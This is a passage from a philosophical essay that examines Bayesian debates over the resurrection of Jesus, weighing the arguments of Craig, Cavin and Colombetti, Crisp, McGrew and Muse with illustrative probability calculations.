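But Cavin and Colombetti's comparison is uneven. They say the hallucination hypothesis has greater scope than the resurrection because its defenders specify that the women, the disciples and Paul would hallucinate at the times and places the New Testament describes. They admit that this makes it "fantastically improbable", but say that plausibility is a separate criterion. So they compare a tailored hallucination hypothesis with an untailored resurrection hypothesis. If Craig may add nothing about appearances, the sceptic should be limited to the claim that somebody hallucinated. Many of the details also make little difference to the comparison. Neither a resurrection nor a hallucination gives much reason to expect fish in particular, so that detail lowers both likelihoods by a similar factor.

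Craig prefers not to use prior probabilities when assessing plausibility, because he thinks the values people assign are "little more than conjectures". Cavin and Colombetti reply that plausibility is just prior probability without mathematical notation, and so is equally conjectural. Davis concedes this but thinks it does little harm to Craig's case. *Assessing the Resurrection Hypothesis* (2023), a blog post that sides with the critics, adds that Craig used Bayes' theorem in 2000, when he called the prior of the resurrection "not low".

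Craig had already answered the charge of ad hocness, because McCullagh makes it too. McCullagh thinks the resurrection has great explanatory scope and power but is ad hoc, meaning that it adds suppositions that existing knowledge does not imply. In Reasonable Faith's *Doctrine of Christ (Part 45)* (2018), a transcript of a class, Craig says the resurrection seems to need "only one new supposition", that God exists, which theists already believe. He thinks rival hypotheses need more. For example, anyone who thinks Jesus survived the cross must assume that the spear thrust into his side was superficial or never happened. Craig also notes that physicists propose new entities such as quarks without anyone calling their theories ad hoc for that reason.

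Cavin and Colombetti, by contrast, count several suppositions in Craig's hypothesis. On his account, God revived Jesus in an immortal body that could enter and leave the physical universe at will. Craig must then suppose that Jesus appeared on the road to Emmaus, in Jerusalem and on a mountain in Galilee. He also needs the Ascension, in which Jesus rises to heaven, to explain why the appearances stopped and why Paul's vision came from the sky.

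Counting suppositions cannot settle this. A single supposition can be less probable than five others put together, and anyone can combine several into one by joining them with "and". Craig's count also leaves out the step from God's existence to this miracle. Even a theist who is certain that God exists could put the probability that God would raise this man at one in a billion. *Shall We Resurrect the Conspiracy Theory*, another page from Craig's organisation, Reasonable Faith, has a better criterion, which is close to Sober's test. It counts only new beliefs that "have no independent evidence".

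Craig's best reply is that the resurrection fits its context. He says a miracle without a context could be a freak of nature, but this one came at the climax of a life in which Jesus claimed divine authority. This context increases the probability that God would choose Jesus for resurrection. Cavin and Colombetti object that scholars disagree sharply about what Jesus claimed, so Craig cannot treat the context as established.

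Disagreement among scholars about whether Jesus made the claims weakens Craig's argument less than its critics suggest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he made them. Suppose also that, if God exists, the chance of God raising Jesus is one in 1,000 if he made the claims and one in a million if he did not. The average is about one in 2,000, which is half the chance Craig would get if he were certain that Jesus made the claims and 500 times the chance he would get if Jesus did not make them. The one in 1,000 figure is a weaker point, because many people have claimed to speak for God and, as far as anyone can tell, God has raised almost none of them from the dead.

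### What physics can exclude

Cavin and Colombetti rest most of their case on the Standard Model, the physical theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. Its equations give a body's next physical state from its current one, and a corpse's next state is almost certainly slightly more decayed. Jesus's body would not have been in that state if God had raised him. They conclude that the theory and the resurrection cannot both be true, so the enormous evidence for the theory counts against the resurrection.

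Davis answers that the equations contain no claim about whether anything non-physical can act on physical things. He thinks his critics have added that claim themselves, and he asks which scientist in which laboratory has proved that miracles never happen. Cavin and Colombetti (2020) answer "All of them taken together" in *The Implausibility and Low Explanatory Power of the Resurrection Hypothesis*. They argue that if water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, God is not making it freeze at 76. Similarly, each of the billions of successful experiments implies that no supernatural agent changed the result.

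Philosophers such as Alvin Plantinga hold that a law of nature describes what happens when no supernatural agent interferes. Cavin and Colombetti reject this condition because nobody could test it. They say that, for all we know, devils have been pushing particles around at CERN to match the predictions. They add that a mother who accepted the condition could not know a glass of juice was safe for her child.

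Cavin and Colombetti are right about the contradiction. If the Standard Model (SM) holds for every body without exception, God did not raise Jesus. In *Supernatural Resurrection and its Incompatibility with the Standard Model of Particle Physics* (2021), they explain that they never denied God's ability to act on physical things. God can do so, "but not without making SM false". The question is then how sure we can be that the theory has no exceptions.

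Experiments help less with this question than Cavin and Colombetti think. The hypothesis that the laws never fail and the hypothesis that they fail only when God raises someone from the dead predict the same results at CERN, so those results cannot favour one over the other. The experiments do count heavily against frequent interference, which is why the mother can trust the juice even if she allows a one-in-a-trillion chance that a demon has poisoned it. Someone who sees little reason to expect God to make such an exception will give the second hypothesis a lower prior, but that prior rests on their judgement about what God would do, and particle physics adds very little to the ordinary observation that the dead stay dead.

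Cavin and Colombetti also use the Standard Model to lower the likelihood. They argue that a body that can leave the universe at will cannot consist of ordinary particles. It could not reflect light or press against a hand, so nobody could have seen or touched it, and the resurrection therefore cannot explain the appearances. Davis replies that any sense of "physical" will do, provided that people could see and touch the body. His critics say this begs the question.

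However, P(E|R) is the probability of the evidence supposing that God did raise Jesus. On that supposition the Standard Model has already had an exception, so we cannot treat it as exceptionless when we ask what happened next. If R and the Standard Model contradict each other, the probability of E given both is undefined. Cavin and Colombetti can use the Standard Model to argue for a low prior, but using it again to lower the likelihood counts the same exception against Craig twice.

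### From a generic God to a particular miracle

The philosopher Thomas Crisp argued in 2009 that historical evidence gives us no good reason to think the resurrection extremely probable. He revived a version of Plantinga's argument that the resurrection cannot be more probable than the existence of God. Crisp accepts McGrew's point that evidence for the miracle also raises the probability that God exists, but he thinks the rise must be small.

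Crisp's argument concerns bare theism, T, the claim that there is some powerful non-physical person. A supernatural resurrection, R, entails T, so R can never be more probable than T on the same evidence. Crisp gives T a probability not much above 0.5 before considering the historical evidence, E. E could raise that probability much further only if E were far more probable if T is true than if T is false. But we can infer almost nothing from T about what this person would do, so T gives us little reason to expect an empty tomb or the disciples' testimony. Crisp concludes that the ratio P(E|T)/P(E|not-T) is either unknowable or not far above 1. Even a ratio of 2 would raise the probability of T only from 50% to 67%, and R could be no more probable than that.

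Crisp applies the same doubt to Swinburne, who gives the evidence a probability of about 0.1 if God became incarnate and 0.001 if not. God may want to keep some distance from people, and Crisp says he has no idea how much. He therefore sees no principled reason to think the ratio of the two probabilities is closer to 100 than to 2 or 5.

McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, replies that a ratio can be enormous even when its numerator is tiny, if its denominator is much smaller. Crisp looks only at P(E|T) and never asks how probable the evidence would be without any god, the question that defenders of the resurrection have put most of their effort into.

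She also thinks it is a mistake to reason about bare theism at all. Suppose she has never heard of Croatia and receives an e-mail from someone called Ante Tiric, who says he lives there and asks her some philosophical questions. The bare hypothesis that some Croatian exists gives her no reason to expect such a message. Crisp's method would have her conclude that the e-mail is very weak evidence that Croatians exist, and therefore that Tiric probably did not write it. In practice, anyone would infer directly that Tiric wrote the e-mail, and from this it would follow that at least one Croatian exists.

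Calculating P(E|T) as an average shows how a vague hypothesis can gain so much. Suppose T has a prior of 50%, the chance that a god would raise Jesus is one in 10,000, and the evidence has a 10% chance if Jesus was raised. Suppose also that, without a resurrection, the evidence is equally probable whether or not there is a god.

| Chance of the evidence without a resurrection | P(E\|T)/P(E\|not-T) | Posterior of T | Posterior of R |
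| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,001 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Theism is equally vague in all three rows. Crisp's generous ratio of 2 is correct in the second row and wrong by a factor of 500 in the third. We can determine which row applies only from the historical evidence, so McGrew is right that Crisp cannot limit the force of that evidence without examining it.

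The e-mail is a less helpful guide to the size of the ratio. McGrew already knows that people exist and write to strangers, and that few of them would invent a Croatian philosopher. She would have been wise to doubt a message from a prince offering her a fortune. We have no such undisputed experience of how often gods raise the dead. Crisp's uncertainty about God's aims is reasonable, but it should be included in the one in 10,000 figure, where it affects the prior of R. If the true figure were one in 10 billion, the posterior of R in the last row would fall to about 0.05%.

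In their 2020 paper, Cavin and Colombetti make a mistake like Crisp's. They define a minimal hypothesis, that Jesus became bodily alive again at some time and in some way. They say it is so vague that the evidence is hardly more likely if it is true than if it is false. They then give it a prior probability of one in 1,000, which they consider absurdly generous, and get a probability of more than 99.8% that Jesus never came back to life. Every detailed version of the resurrection entails the minimal hypothesis, so none of them can be more probable than it.

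That last step is correct, but the ratio needs an argument. Suppose versions in which Jesus appeared to his followers soon after his death account for only 1% of the minimal hypothesis's probability, and the evidence has a 10% chance under those versions. The evidence then has at least a one-in-1,000 chance under the minimal hypothesis. If it has a one-in-a-million chance otherwise, the Bayes factor is about 1,000, and the prior of one in 1,000 rises to about 50%.

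### A God who leaves room for doubt

Crisp used God's possible wish to stay hidden as an objection to the argument for the resurrection. Ethan Muse uses a similar idea to defend a miracle in Lanciano, Italy, where a church keeps what Catholics believe are bread and wine that turned into flesh and blood. Critics object that if God had preserved these relics, they would be perfectly preserved. Muse replies that God gives honest seekers enough evidence but leaves determined sceptics an excuse for doubt.

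Muse also holds that people must be able to identify God as a miracle's source before they accept the religion in question. Otherwise, the miracle could not be evidence for that religion. A critic argued in 2026 that the first of these two views sets an upper limit on how strong the evidence can be, and the second sets a lower limit. If the lower limit is at or above the upper one, no miracle can do what Muse wants, because God, as Muse describes him, does not produce evidence strong enough to identify him.

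The next table shows what happens when the miracle hypothesis also includes a wish to leave room for doubt. The percentages, again invented, give the chance of each kind of evidence under each of three hypotheses.

| Evidence | A God who leaves room for doubt | A God with no such aim | No miracles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing notable | 50% | 20% | 98.99% |
| Striking but imperfect | 49% | 20% | 1% |
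| Overwhelming | 1% | 60% | 0.01% |

Each column has to add up to 100%, so the added aim can make imperfect evidence more probable only by making other evidence less probable. For striking but imperfect evidence, the Bayes factor against "no miracles" rises from 20 to 49. For overwhelming evidence, it falls from 6,000 to 100. Muse's explanation of the relics therefore weakens his argument when he turns to a stronger case.

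But 100 is still more than 49. Overwhelming evidence is surprising if God leaves room for doubt, but even more surprising if there are no miracles, so it still favours such a God over naturalism. Evidence can straightforwardly confirm a hypothesis that makes it improbable, contrary to what the critic infers, as long as the rival hypotheses make it even less probable. The objection has more force when the rival is another supernatural being. Overwhelming evidence favours a God with no wish to hide over Muse's God by 60 to 1, and it would equally favour any other being that could work miracles and had no reason to be discreet. Muse wants miracles to show which God is responsible, so he cannot ignore those rivals.

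There may also be a gap between the two limits, as the critic allows. Suppose a seeker gives a miracle prior odds of 1 to 100 and needs a probability of 90% to believe, while God avoids raising that person's probability above 99.99%. Evidence with a Bayes factor between 900 and about one million satisfies both conditions. For a sceptic with prior odds of one to a billion, even a Bayes factor of one million raises the probability only to 0.1%. A God could therefore convince seekers and leave sceptics unconvinced with the same miracle, so the two views do not contradict each other.

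Muse wants his case to persuade people strongly disposed to doubt, which makes the gap harder for him to use. Bringing the more doubtful person to 90% would take a Bayes factor of nine billion, and the same factor would raise the seeker's probability to 99.999999%. Muse would have to say what excuse remains at that point and show that his evidence falls below it.

He could avoid the difficulty by applying the hidden God to Lanciano and a God with no such aim to Fátima. Suppose the relics are striking but imperfect, the evidence from Fátima is overwhelming, and the two pieces of evidence are independent on each hypothesis. If God leaves room for doubt, the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%. If God has no such aim, it is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. Taking the higher figure for each miracle gives 0.49 × 0.6, or about 29%, which is more than the probability on either hypothesis.

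### One rule for both sides

Believers and sceptics should count the improbability of each added assumption once, and use the same version of a hypothesis for its prior and its likelihood. They can count it in the prior, by making the assumption part of the hypothesis, or in the likelihood, by averaging over the assumption and its alternatives. Craig leaves it out when he treats the resurrection as needing only God's existence and then says the resurrection makes the appearances extremely probable. Cavin and Colombetti count it twice when they use physics against both the prior and the likelihood.

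The rule applies to the comparison between Fodor's explanation and the resurrection. With the invented figures used earlier, his story of a moved body, visions and group experiences had a probability of one in 1,250, which made it 800 times as probable as a resurrection with a prior of one in a million. But his story includes the followers' experiences, which a resurrection alone does not. If the one in a million was for a resurrection alone, and a risen Jesus had a 20% chance of appearing mainly to his followers, the prior for both together is one in five million, and Fodor's story is 4,000 times as probable. If the one in a million already included those appearances, the figure of 800 was right and the prior should not be divided by five.

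The likelihoods must then refer to those same two versions. Suppose the Gospels' scenes of shared meals and touching are 10,000 times as probable if Jesus rose and appeared to his followers as they are if Fodor's story is true. The resurrection would then be two and a half times as probable as the story. A sceptic could add to the story that later writers invented the scenes, which would make them much less surprising, but would then have to multiply the one in 1,250 by the probability that writers would invent them.
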